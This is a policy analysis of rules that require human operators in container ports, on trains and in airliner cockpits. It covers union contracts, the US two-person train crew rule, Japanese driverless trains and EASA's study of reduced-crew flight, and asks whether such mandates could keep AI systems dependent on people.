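The ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction" dates from the 2018 contract. By 2024 the employers wanted more semi-automated equipment, and the union wanted tighter limits. ILA members struck for three days that October, their first coastwide strike since 1977, and returned to work with a pay offer but no agreement on automation. *Zero automation tolerance* (Angell, 2024) reported that talks broke down again in November over semi-automated equipment. The union's leaders then met Donald Trump, the president-elect, who publicly took their side.

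The two parties reached a deal in January 2025, a week before a second strike was due. It raised the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved it (Schuler, 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*).

Nothing in this dispute suggests that a labor shortage was pushing employers to automate. Dock jobs in the United States pay well and attract many more applicants than openings. When the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach offered about 3,000 casual jobs in 2004, roughly 300,000 people applied. American employers have reason to automate because dockworkers are expensive and can stop trade by striking, and both reasons would apply even in a country with plenty of young workers.

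### Selling the right to automate on the West Coast

The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents West Coast dockworkers, has repeatedly given up restrictions on machinery in return for money and guarantees. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) gives the text of the first such bargain. The union dropped rules on gang sizes and on handling the same cargo more than once, and employers gained the right to use labor-saving devices. In return, existing workers got guaranteed employment and better pay and benefits.

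Trade boomed during the Vietnam War, and by 1966 the fund that paid for the agreement had accumulated $13 million. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union voted to pay about 10,000 dockworkers $1,200 each, and the next contract dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' work a week. Containers then sharply reduced the amount of work, and the ILWU struck for a total of 134 days in 1971 and 1972.

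In 2008 the union explicitly accepted the employers' right to automate. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, says that dockworkers received training, more of the maintenance and repair work, and a guarantee of 40 hours' pay a week. Employers kept the right to automate in the 2023 negotiations, and the current contract runs until July 2028. S&P Global reported that the new deal specified how many mechanics would work at automated terminals, but that the union had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions.

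Most employers with the right to automate have not used it. The UCLA Labor Center (2023) found some automation at only three of the 12 container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, nine years after the first automated equipment arrived.

Employers argue that automation has created work for ILWU dockworkers. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a study that the employers sponsored, found that the ILWU workforce grew between 2015 and 2021, and that paid hours rose more than twice as much at the automated terminals as at the others. But the period ended with a pandemic import boom. Total hours can rise when more containers arrive, even if each container needs less labor, and an automated terminal may draw cargo from neighbouring terminals. The Congressional Research Service (2025) likewise warns that changes in trade volume can outweigh the effect of automation on jobs. Hours worked per container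 would be a better test of that effect.

These contracts protect current workers more than they protect the jobs themselves, so a workforce becomes cheaper to buy out as it ages. If a port promised to pay 1,000 dockworkers $100,000 a year until they retired, it would owe $2 billion if they had an average of 20 years left, but only $800 million if they had eight. It could then leave their posts empty without dismissing anyone. An ageing workforce can therefore weaken a rule that requires human workers, even where employers have no difficulty recruiting.

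### Australia and Rotterdam

The Maritime Union of Australia (MUA) is trying, in the middle of a contract, to stop DP World's plan to introduce automated trucks at its four Australian container terminals. The union says the plan could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, or about 60% of the dock workforce. The figure comes from a public campaign, so it may be near the upper end of the likely range. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026) reported in July that the union wanted a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs were at risk.

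The MUA cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028, so DP World has about two years to install equipment before then. The union wants the government to change the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment law, so that workers can bargain over new technology. In a report prepared with the union, the campaign group CICTAR says wages have fallen from about half of DP World's Australian revenue to about a third. The dispute is over who should benefit from automation, and neither the union's demands nor CICTAR's case depends on a shortage of dockworkers.

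Rotterdam has had automated terminals since 1993, and its unions have mostly fought over the terms of automation. In 2013 they took industrial action for several weeks at APM Terminals, a large international operator, before accepting a compromise. The company's new terminal at Maasvlakte 2 then opened with remotely controlled quay cranes, which the ILA contract would forbid. Workers struck for 24 hours in January 2016 over expected job losses, and the employers later agreed to protect permanent jobs until 2020.

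In October 2025, several hundred of the port's lashers, employed by two specialist firms, went on strike over pay for several days. The strike disrupted container handling across the port, including at terminals with driverless yard vehicles. The lashers had this power without any special rule, because ships cannot safely sail with unsecured containers and no machine can yet do all of their work.

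Lashers are therefore closer to a human chokepoint than the crane operators whom the ILA contract protects, but that position depends on the limits of today's machines. Manufacturers already sell equipment that removes some container locks on the quay, and each successful strike gives terminal operators another reason to buy it.

### Automated ports in China, South Korea and Japan

Shanghai's Yangshan Phase 4 and Qingdao's automated terminal both opened in 2017. State-controlled port groups decided to build them, and no independent union could demand a ban or a strike vote. Knatz and her co-authors describe Yangshan as a demonstration project for the port and for ZPMC, the Shanghai company that makes much of the world's port equipment. They also report high turnover among Chinese dockworkers, which gives terminals a reason not to spend money on training. Better pay might solve part of this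 retention problem.

When the Qingdao terminal opened, its operator said nine people could do work on a ship that had previously taken 60. This would be an 85% cut in the crew handling the ship, not in everyone the terminal employs. The count may not include all the lashers, technicians and planners.

South Korea opened its first fully automated terminal in Busan in April 2024. The Busan Port Authority, a public corporation, built it, and the government presented it mainly as a way to compete with other large ports and support Korean equipment makers. Another automated terminal is under construction in Incheon. Terminal Industries, which sells software for container yards, says the project entered its final construction phase in March 2026 and will need no drivers or yard operators. The company also lists labor shortages among the reasons for ports to automate, but it has a commercial interest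 in saying so and gives no figures for Incheon.

Like Japan's planned cargo road, both Korean terminals are new, so they have no drivers to dismiss, but they may take cargo from older terminals that do employ drivers. A contract that covers only existing jobs gives those drivers little protection. The ILA contract addresses this by also covering new terminals whose operators belong to USMX or otherwise come under the agreement.

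Japan has automated less but gives labor shortages more weight. In 2022, its transport ministry published an action plan on the shortage of port workers, and it subsidizes remotely operated yard cranes. The ministry presents much of the technology as support for dockworkers, and the national employers' association consults the unions on changes that affect their members' work. One terminal in Nagoya has used driverless vehicles since the 2000s, but most Japanese terminals still employ drivers.

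The survey by Knatz and colleagues, which asked managers why they had automated, also shows the state's role. More than half gave no weight to subsidies. The four who rated subsidies a key reason were split evenly between China and Japan.

### Whether automated terminals are faster or cheaper

Most of the evidence suggests that automated terminals cost less to run but are no faster than conventional ones. This evidence comes largely from interviews and surveys, because terminal operators rarely publish performance data.

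McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* reports a 2017 survey of more than 40 port executives, equipment suppliers and other specialists. The table compares their expectations with the results they reported, and with McKinsey's estimate of the results a new terminal would need to justify its higher construction cost.

| | Expected | Reported | Needed to justify the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
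| Operating costs | 25–55% lower | 15–35% lower | 25% lower, or 10% lower with the productivity gain below |
| Productivity | 10–35% higher | 7–15% lower | No gain, or 30% higher |

One executive told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals averaged just over 20 moves an hour, compared with more than 35 at many conventional ones. McKinsey's survey collected respondents' impressions and is nine years old, so newer equipment may do better. Qingdao's operator has since claimed several world records for crane speed, but a record on one ship is weak evidence of a terminal's usual speed.

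The International Transport Forum also concluded in its 2021 review that automated ports are generally no more productive, and that a port's size, location and organisation matter more. Whether automation lowers the total cost of handling a container depends largely on local wages. According to Hansa, the Forum recommended flexible labor pools, which can send more people when a very large ship arrives, over machines that work best with a steady flow. It made this recommendation on the condition that enough workers are available, and an ageing country may not have them.

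GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) draws on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Others valued it for stacking containers more densely. A few American ports and operators thought it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, by which time the equipment might need replacing. GAO also looked for published studies and performance data but did not find enough to draw broad conclusions.

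Knatz and her co-authors collected the most systematic data by surveying managers at 32 of the 62 automated terminals. The managers rated 14 possible reasons for automating from 0 to 7, and then rated the benefits. Safety was the highest-rated reason, averaging 6.28. Thirteen managers rated labor costs a 7 as a reason, and 11 of them reported equally large benefits. On average, though, managers reported a smaller fall in the cost per container than they had expected. The managers were judging projects their own companies had chosen, and the survey had no comparison group of conventional terminals.

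The survey's 14 reasons for automating did not include labor shortages, so it can't show whether shortages led ports to automate. The closest reason was avoiding illness and labor disputes, which only five managers gave the highest rating. GAO cites only one industry source on this point, who said that automation was seen as a necessity in some European countries because of labor shortages.

Studies that unions and employers paid for reach opposite conclusions, partly because they measure different things. *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation, reports that research for dockers' unions found no productivity gain from full automation. According to the trade journal AJOT, Nacht and Henry's research for the West Coast employers found that the two automated terminals they studied handled far more containers per acre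 than conventional ones. Both findings could be true of a terminal with slow cranes and dense stacks. Density matters a great deal to a port with no room to expand.

Automation may also replace one labor shortage with another. McKinsey's respondents said their biggest problem was filling specialized technical posts, and that even experienced engineers could need five years of training. A port that automates because it can't find drivers will need fewer people, but it will have to compete for engineers with other industries that are automating.

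If automated terminals are no faster and take more than a decade to pay for themselves, American employers give up little by accepting the ILA's restrictions. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that they would tolerate a requirement for human operators once machines became much better than people.

### The limits of a mandate held by contract

USMX and the ILA can change their contract whenever they agree to, and most of its obligations lapse in 2030 unless they renew it. Port equipment lasts for decades, so a terminal operator can comply with the contract and still choose cranes that it could run with fewer people after 2030.

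The contract also binds only its parties. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that it covers 24,000 employees in 14 ports. Shippers can send some of their cargo through the West Coast, Canada or Mexico, and they are likely to divert more if the ILA's rules become more costly. The public can't enforce the contract or object if the parties drop the ban.

Renewing the contract limits on automation depends on the power of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) to stop trade. Labor Notes argues that employers want automation partly to weaken strikes, so each job the union gives up could make the next one harder to defend. A labor shortage could make ILA members harder to replace, but also more willing to accept a buyout.

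The largest problem with using union contracts to limit AI is that the union may have good reasons to trade the limits away. West Coast dockworkers gave up restrictions on machinery in 1960 and 2008 in exchange for pay and security, as a union is entitled to do for its members. If those restrictions had also kept AI systems dependent on people, everyone else would have lost that protection without taking part in the negotiations. A government that wanted that protection to last would have to require human operators by law, so that employers and dockworkers could not bargain the requirement away.

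## Train crew-size rules and driver-only operation

Since June 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* rule has required most American trains to carry at least two crew members. A railroad may run a train with one person if it can show that doing so is at least as safe. American railroads object to the rule mainly because of its cost. The effects of a staff shortage are easier to see in Japan, Britain and Germany, which have all struggled to find enough drivers or signallers.

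### What the crew does at each grade of automation

The driver controls the train's speed, obeys signals and watches the track. A British guard traditionally works the doors, tells the driver when it is safe to leave and protects the train after an accident. On an American freight train, the driver is called the engineer, and the conductor leads the crew, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. An attendant helps passengers and may lead an evacuation, but doesn't drive.

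Engineers grade automation by how much of this work the train does itself. The grades come from international standards, except for GoA2.5, which Japan added. The last column follows MLIT but also includes JR Kyushu's newer service.

| Grade | What the equipment does | Who must be on board | Where Japan uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Nothing | A driver, who goes by sight | Trams |
| GoA1 | Brakes if the driver misses a stop signal | A driver, with or without a guard | Most ordinary lines |
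| GoA2 | Accelerates, brakes and stops at stations | A driver, who watches the track and can take over | Some subways |
| GoA2.5 | Much the same | An attendant at the front, without a driver's licence, who can make an emergency stop | JR Kyushu's Kashii Line |
| GoA3 | Drives without anyone watching the track | An attendant, anywhere on the train | Some monorails |
| GoA4 | Runs the whole service | Nobody | Some automated urban lines |

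In driver-only operation, the driver still drives the train manually but also operates the doors, usually using mirrors or cameras, so the train can run without a guard.

Unattended trains have run for decades, but mostly on lines designed for them. MLIT describes the lines in Japan that carry them as having no level crossings, screen doors on the platforms, short distances between stations and a walkway along the track for staff. Ordinary lines were built for trains with drivers, and a car can get stuck on a crossing or a person can wander onto the track.

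### The American two-person rule

Railroads cut the average crew from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) became interested in crew size after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 and killed 47 people. It proposed a two-person rule in 2016, dropped it in 2019, and adopted the present version in April 2024. The Eleventh Circuit upheld that version in its 2026 ruling.

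What a railroad must do to use one person depends on its size and cargo.

| Railroad | Cargo | Condition for a one-person crew |
|---|---|---|
| Large (Class I) | Any | FRA approval |
| Smaller, with a one-person service at least two years old in June 2024 | Any | Notice to the FRA and extra safety procedures |
| Smaller, with a new one-person service | No hazardous materials | Notice to the FRA and extra safety procedures |
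| Smaller, with a new one-person service | Hazardous materials | FRA approval |

Some tourist and passenger trains are exempt, as are trains that a person drives by remote control. To win approval, a railroad must submit a detailed risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The public gets 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. Luczak's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* quotes another Railway Age editor, William Vantuono, who thinks the rule makes one-person trains "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The judges in the majority regarded similar claims by the railroads as speculation.

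An exception for equally safe trains would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to limit AI. A railroad could qualify by proving that its software drives well, but dependence on people would start to matter only once software can do that.

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applications and for keeping exemptions. It counted no extra wages, since the large railroads already run their main lines with at least two people. The railroads replied that the largest cost was the savings they would lose by not moving to one-person crews. In a hypothetical case, if they could do without 10,000 conductors who each cost $130,000 a year, the rule would cost them $1.3 billion a year. Which estimate is closer depends on whether the FRA would approve one-person trains.

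### The court case and the states

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected their petitions by two votes to one. The majority held that the FRA had broad power to make safety rules and did not need conclusive statistics before making them. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, thought the agency had failed to explain why it changed its position after 2019 and should have counted labor costs.

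The railroads have since asked all the court's judges to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). The court doesn't appear to have answered yet, so the rule remains in force.

The first Trump administration withdrew the 2016 proposal, but the second defended the 2024 rule in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, thanked it for doing so. Support for a crew rule can evidently cross party lines when a large union wants it. The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew by law. Because the rule is only a regulation, a later administration could repeal it without a vote in Congress, though it would have to give reasons that satisfied a court.

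Several states, including California, Nevada, Minnesota and Ohio, have their own crew-size laws. The FRA expects its rule, including the exceptions, to override them. In 2019 it tried to override them without setting a minimum crew size of its own, but another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw that decision out in 2021. Sixteen states nevertheless supported the FRA in the recent case. If the railroads eventually win, they may face different crew requirements as their trains cross state lines, which would make one-person operation harder to organise.

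### Whether a second person makes trains safer

The evidence for the American rule is mostly testimony and research on how crews work. The FRA relied on six research reports about the mental demands of the job and how engineers and conductors catch each other's mistakes. It noted that some trains are now nearly three miles long, and that one person can't easily secure such a train with hand brakes. Most main lines now have Positive Train Control, which stops a train before a collision or a derailment caused by speeding, but the FRA listed eight of a conductor's safety tasks that the system does not perform.

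More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule, but rail unions had campaigned for it, so the count is weak evidence either way. A former engineer described how his conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to wave a small child off the track after the horn and bell had failed. Stories like this show that a second person sometimes saves a life, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a lone driver with better equipment would do as well.

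Statistical evidence on the safety of one-person crews is thin. In 2016 the FRA admitted that it had no reliable data on whether they were more or less safe, and in 2024 it still could not put a value on the rule's benefits. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The FRA also cited a rise of more than 40% between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error. But nearly all main-line freight trains had two-person crews throughout those years, so smaller crews can't explain the rise. It might equally suggest that a second person doesn't prevent many errors.

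British evidence is more useful on the narrower question of who should close the doors, because trains with and without guards have run on the same network since the 1980s. In January 2017 the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, concluded that drivers on the Southern network could do this safely if they had suitable equipment, procedures and training. It also asked for better camera images and platform lighting. The industry's safety body, RSSB, found no evidence in accident data that driver-only departures were more dangerous, though according to research done for RSSB, removing the guard can affect the likelihood and severity of an accident.

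Investigators have reported cases of trains dragging passengers whose hands or bags were caught in doors that only the driver had checked. Guards have also made fatal mistakes. In Liverpool in 2011, a guard signalled a train to leave while a 16-year-old girl was leaning against it, and she fell beneath it and died.

A guard may prevent door accidents, and can also lead passengers away from a fire, deal with an assault or help someone in a wheelchair at an unstaffed station. These other benefits are harder to measure, and a railway could keep most of them by employing an attendant with less training.

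### The British guards' disputes

In 2016, about a third of British trains ran without a guard operating the doors. Southern, which runs commuter trains south of London, then moved most of its remaining guards into a new "on-board supervisor" role and made drivers responsible for the doors. A supervisor would normally still be on board, but the train could leave without one.

The guards' union, the RMT, began a long series of strikes in April 2016, and members of ASLEF, the drivers' union, later joined the dispute. The drivers settled in November 2017 for a 28.5% pay rise over five years and a promise of a second, safety-trained person on board except in exceptional circumstances. Similar disputes spread to Merseyrail, Northern, Greater Anglia and South Western Railway, and several operators agreed to keep a guard.

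Southern's managers had a practical reason to want the exception. Under the old arrangement, a guard calling in sick could force them to cancel a train that had a driver and several hundred passengers waiting.

A shortage can also strengthen a mandate's defenders. Southern had too few drivers and relied on overtime, so ASLEF's refusal to work overtime in December 2016 caused widespread cancellations without a full strike. With enough drivers, the company could have resisted for longer.

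In 2025 the government decided to lower the minimum age for train drivers from 20 to 18, noting that the average driver was 48 and that 30% would reach retirement age by 2029. The change makes more people eligible but keeps the requirement for a driver.

### Japan's attendants and driverless Shinkansen

Japanese railways have run rural trains with only a driver for decades and are now doing so in the largest cities. JR East, which serves Tokyo and the north-east, removed the conductor from ten-car local trains on the Joban Line and six-car trains on the Nambu Line in March 2025. It plans to extend this to the Yamanote Line, Tokyo's central loop, by about 2030.

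Removing conductors does not relieve a shortage of drivers. Fukui Railway, a small company on the Sea of Japan coast, cut its timetable in October 2023 because it had too few drivers. Japan decided in 2024 to lower the minimum age for train drivers from 20 to 18, and Britain decided to do the same in 2025. The Japan Times (2023) reported that railways had avoided putting self-driving trains on existing lines because of the safety risks, but were reconsidering as the pool of potential drivers shrank.

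JR Kyushu, in the south-west, was the first to remove the licensed driver from an ordinary line. Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Launches Driverless Trains on Kashii Line* reported that the company would start the service in March 2024, after three years of tests, because it expected trouble recruiting drivers. The Kashii Line, near Fukuoka, is 25 kilometres long and has 16 stations and 46 level crossings, according to the article. The train drives itself, while an attendant at the front watches the track and stops the train in an emergency.

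JR Kyushu added automatic driving to its existing train control system and relied on an attendant to spot what the equipment could not detect. This required less new equipment than a fully driverless train would. Hiraguri (2022), of Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, explains that the rules were written on the assumption that trains without a driver would use continuous automatic control. More than 90% of Japan's network has an older system, the kind JR Kyushu built on, that checks a train only at certain points, and replacing it on quiet rural lines would cost far too much.

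The attendant therefore still does something the train can't, at least on a line with crossings. But the job takes less training than driving, so the company can draw on many more people. JR Kyushu plans to run parts of the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines the same way by late 2027, at a cost of about ¥3 billion, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*. Licensed drivers will ride along at first.

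JR East is planning a larger change for its high-speed trains. The Shinkansen has no level crossings and already has continuous train control, so automation is easier there. JR East (2024) set out these steps for the Joetsu Shinkansen, which connects Tokyo with Niigata:

- **Fiscal 2028:** trains between Nagaoka and the Niigata depot, a distance of 60.8 kilometres, drive themselves with a driver on board (GoA2).
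- **Fiscal 2029:** empty trains run with nobody on board (GoA4) over the 5.1 kilometres between Niigata Station and the depot.
- **Mid-2030s:** automatic driving reaches Tokyo, after which passenger trains run without a driver (GoA3) and empty trains without anyone.

The Hokuriku and Tohoku Shinkansen would follow. The company's reasons include population decline, changing expectations of work, energy savings and freedom to add trains when demand rises. It also wants to lead the world in the technology, so a shortage of drivers is only part of the explanation. Under the plan, passenger trains will still carry an attendant to guide people out in an emergency, according to Jiji Press' *上越新幹線で自動運転 運転士不在、30年代中ごろに* (2023). JR Central intends to introduce automatic driving on the Tokyo–Osaka line from around 2028 but will keep its drivers.

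### German trains without signallers

Many German regional trains already run with a driver and no guard, although the regional authorities that pay for them often require guards on a share of services. Operators can save little more by removing guards. When they run short of drivers, they cancel trains. Eurobahn, which runs regional services in North Rhine-Westphalia, has repeatedly cut its timetable for this reason.

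The shortage of signallers has had wider effects. A signaller sets the points and signals for a stretch of line, and in Germany some still do this with levers more than a century old. If no qualified signaller is available for a shift, the signal box closes and every train on that stretch stops, however many drivers are at work. In August 2013, holidays and illness left so few signallers at Mainz that Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, kept many trains out of the city's main station for weeks. Similar closures have since disrupted smaller lines.

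Mainz was short of signallers because Deutsche Bahn had trained too few people for this specialised job, not because Germany had run out of workers. Signallers have to learn the layout of each box, so the company can't simply send one from another city. It now trains people from other careers in well under a year, compared with three years for an apprentice. It is also building electronic boxes from which a few people can control long stretches of line, but these are expensive and take many years.

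Trains therefore can't run without the signaller in an old signal box, while most guards aren't essential in this way. But Germany depends on its signallers because of old equipment, and Deutsche Bahn is spending heavily to end that dependence.

### How many people one line needs

On a hypothetical line, trains run every 15 minutes for 18 hours a day, and a round trip takes two and a half hours including turnarounds. The line needs ten trains in service at once, or 1,260 train-hours a week (10 × 18 × 7). If each employee averages 20 hours a week on a moving train, after allowing for leave, sickness, training and breaks, each onboard position requires 63 employees.

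When no driver is on board, the example assumes that the railway keeps three licensed drivers on call along the line to rescue stranded trains, which takes another 19 people. An unattended service also needs one extra controller on duty, which takes about six more people.

| | Licensed drivers | Guards or attendants | Extra controllers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and guard | 63 | 63 | 0 | 126 |
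| Driver only | 63 | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Attendant at the front (GoA2.5) | 19 | 63 | 0 | 82 |
| Unattended (GoA4) | 19 | 0 | 6 | 25 |

Suppose 13 drivers retire and the railway can't replace them. The remaining 50 can cover 1,000 train-hours, so the railway must cancel about one train in five, whether or not its trains carry guards. Driver-only operation halves the staff but eases this shortage only if some of the guards retrain as drivers. Using attendants solves the shortage at once, though the railway then employs 19 more people than under driver-only operation. A company mainly concerned with its wage bill would choose driver-only operation, while one that couldn't find drivers might accept the larger staff.

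### Whether shortage removes the post or the licence

These cases suggest that railways respond to a shortage first by lowering the requirements for a job, and eliminate the job later, if at all. This pattern could be tested in other industries. Japan and Britain lowered the minimum age for drivers, and Deutsche Bahn shortened its training. JR Kyushu replaced the driver with an attendant, and even JR East's plan for the 2030s keeps a person on every passenger train. The jobs that railways did abolish were mostly those of guards and conductors, often to save money and long before drivers became scarce.

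The evidence for this order is still weak, because technology could produce it without any labor shortage. A railway can't remove the last person from a line with 46 level crossings until the train can detect a stuck car by itself. If JR Kyushu withdrew its attendants soon after such equipment became available, while attendants were still easy to recruit, cost would explain the change better than a shortage.

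Lowering the qualifications for a required post could help the mandate survive, because the post would be easier to fill and the government would have less need to abolish it. But if the rule is meant to limit AI, the person's skill matters as much as their presence. An attendant can stop a train that is running dangerously but can't drive it if the railway has to switch off the software. After twenty years of recruiting attendants, the railway might have too few drivers to run its trains by hand, even if it had always followed a rule requiring someone at the front.

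## Pilots, air traffic controllers and reduced-crew flight

Railways short of drivers have begun to put less qualified people at the front of the train, but airlines can't do this with the second pilot because regulators in Europe and the United States require two licensed pilots on airliners. A foreign government can also turn away an airline that falls below international standards. Manufacturers have asked Europe's regulator to relax the requirement for part of long flights, so far without success. The rule remains in place despite years of complaints about a pilot shortage, which has been less serious than the shortage of air traffic controllers.

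### Why airliners carry two pilots

In the 1950s, a cockpit might hold a captain, co-pilot, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better equipment replaced the navigator and radio operator. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets. Regulators therefore accepted a smaller crew once the equipment could do the work, without a shortage of flight engineers forcing them to.

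The two remaining pilots divide the work. One flies or manages the autopilot, while the other monitors the flight, talks to controllers and checks the first pilot's actions. Each can also take over if the other falls ill. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated in flight. In all 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. The contrast is large, although the figures are old and compare different kinds of flying.

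EU rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial aircraft that is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). American rules also require at least two pilots on airline flights.

The European certification standard for large aircraft is more flexible because it doesn't fix the number of pilots. The manufacturer must show that the crew can handle the workload, including navigation, communications and decisions in an emergency. Some small jets, such as the HondaJet, have passed a similar test with one pilot, provided the autopilot works. Rutten and her co-authors explain the stricter operating rule for airliners partly by the number of people a crash would kill.

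### One pilot in the cruise, or one throughout

Manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce the crew. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots are at the controls for take-off and landing, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight.

| | At the controls for take-off and landing | At the controls in the cruise | Pilots on board a 13-hour flight |
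|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Two | Two | Three or four |
| Extended minimum crew | Two | One | Two |
| Single pilot | One | One | One, with help from automation or the ground |

Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that allowing one pilot to fly alone during cruise would let airlines send two pilots on some flights that now need three or four. This would cut the number of pilots on those flights by between a third and a half. Short flights already carry only two pilots and would still need both, so the change would do little for a country short of pilots for domestic services.

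Even the long-haul saving depends on a second change in the law. European limits on working hours would normally stop two pilots from flying such long routes, regardless of how well one of them slept during the flight. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assumed that regulators would keep those limits, so they expected no economic benefit.

### What the European study found

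EASA commissioned the study from research institutes led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In an Airbus A320 simulator, they studied fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the other experiment, run in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The researchers examined workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and when equipment failed.

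The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. Pilots may already nap in their seats under present rules, but for no more than 45 minutes. Rutten and colleagues compared the longer absence with normal two-pilot flight and found several problems:

- **Incapacitation.** An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is confused but still conscious.
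- **Sleep inertia.** Research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure kept the waking pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants in the A350 experiment found this hard to obey, particularly when the captain was the one waking up.
- **Cross-checks.** One pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport during a medical emergency. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.
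- **Toilet breaks.** The pilot at the controls would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

Some results were more favourable. Crews responded to an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did in normal operation, and the A320 experiment detected no effect of sleep inertia on performance. However, the A320 experiment had few participants, and they said they found it difficult to work as a crew again after one of them had been asleep.

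The study could not demonstrate that one-pilot cruise is as safe as two-pilot cruise, which is a weaker finding than showing that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use, so the study could not assess whether those systems would solve the problems. EASA limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs, so a manufacturer with a better cockpit could ask the agency to reconsider.

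Flying the whole way with one pilot would be harder to justify, because nobody else would be in the cockpit to take over if the pilot collapsed during take-off. One proposal is to have a pilot on the ground supervise several flights and step in when needed, but this would require a secure and reliable data link. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would save no labor. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself, from take-off to landing at an airport it had selected. As with the American exception for equally safe trains, a regulator would be approving a machine that might no longer need its crew.

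### What EASA and Airbus have done since

EASA had begun to scale back its plans before it published the study in June 2025. It started work in 2023 on rules to allow one-pilot cruise, but in January 2025 it narrowed this work to "smart cockpit" technology, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the decision had been delayed from 2027 to 2030. EASA now wants airlines to use the new systems with two pilots first, and would consider a smaller crew only after seeing evidence that the systems improve safety.

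Airbus had hoped to introduce reduced crews on long flights by 2025 through Project Connect, with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific. Airbus has also tested Dragonfly, a set of functions that can divert an airliner and land it if the pilots cannot. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects such projects to stay at the research stage for some years without support from regulators.

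EASA's approach makes sense for preventing accidents, because pilots can correct the new systems' mistakes while engineers collect data. But as with the dockworkers' cranes, the rule could stay in force while the equipment became able to operate without people.

### Manufacturers and pilots' unions

Supporters of one-pilot cruise argue that little happens during most of a long flight and that reducing the crew would save money and ease the pilot shortage. Airbus also made a safety argument, telling Travel Tomorrow that crews could organise their time in the cockpit better and the resting pilot would sleep in a proper rest area instead of a seat.

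The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, replies that governments should require more rest rather than allow smaller crews. *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), by a writer for the union's magazine, describes the union's campaign with European and international pilots' groups. By late 2025, 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators had signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. Nobody submitted a proposal for reduced crews to the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. ALPA credits its own preparation, but EASA's failure to establish that smaller crews would be as safe would also have discouraged a proposal.

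Pilots are tired even under present rules. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 77% of 7,200 respondents had experienced at least one microsleep, a lapse of a few seconds, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A European pilots' union published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Airbus could cite the result to argue for longer rest during the flight, while the unions could answer that a pilot flying alone has nobody to wake him if he falls asleep.

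Pilots also want to protect their jobs, and manufacturers want to sell aircraft. On present evidence, the pilots' unions have the stronger safety case, mainly because the manufacturers have not published what would replace the second pilot.

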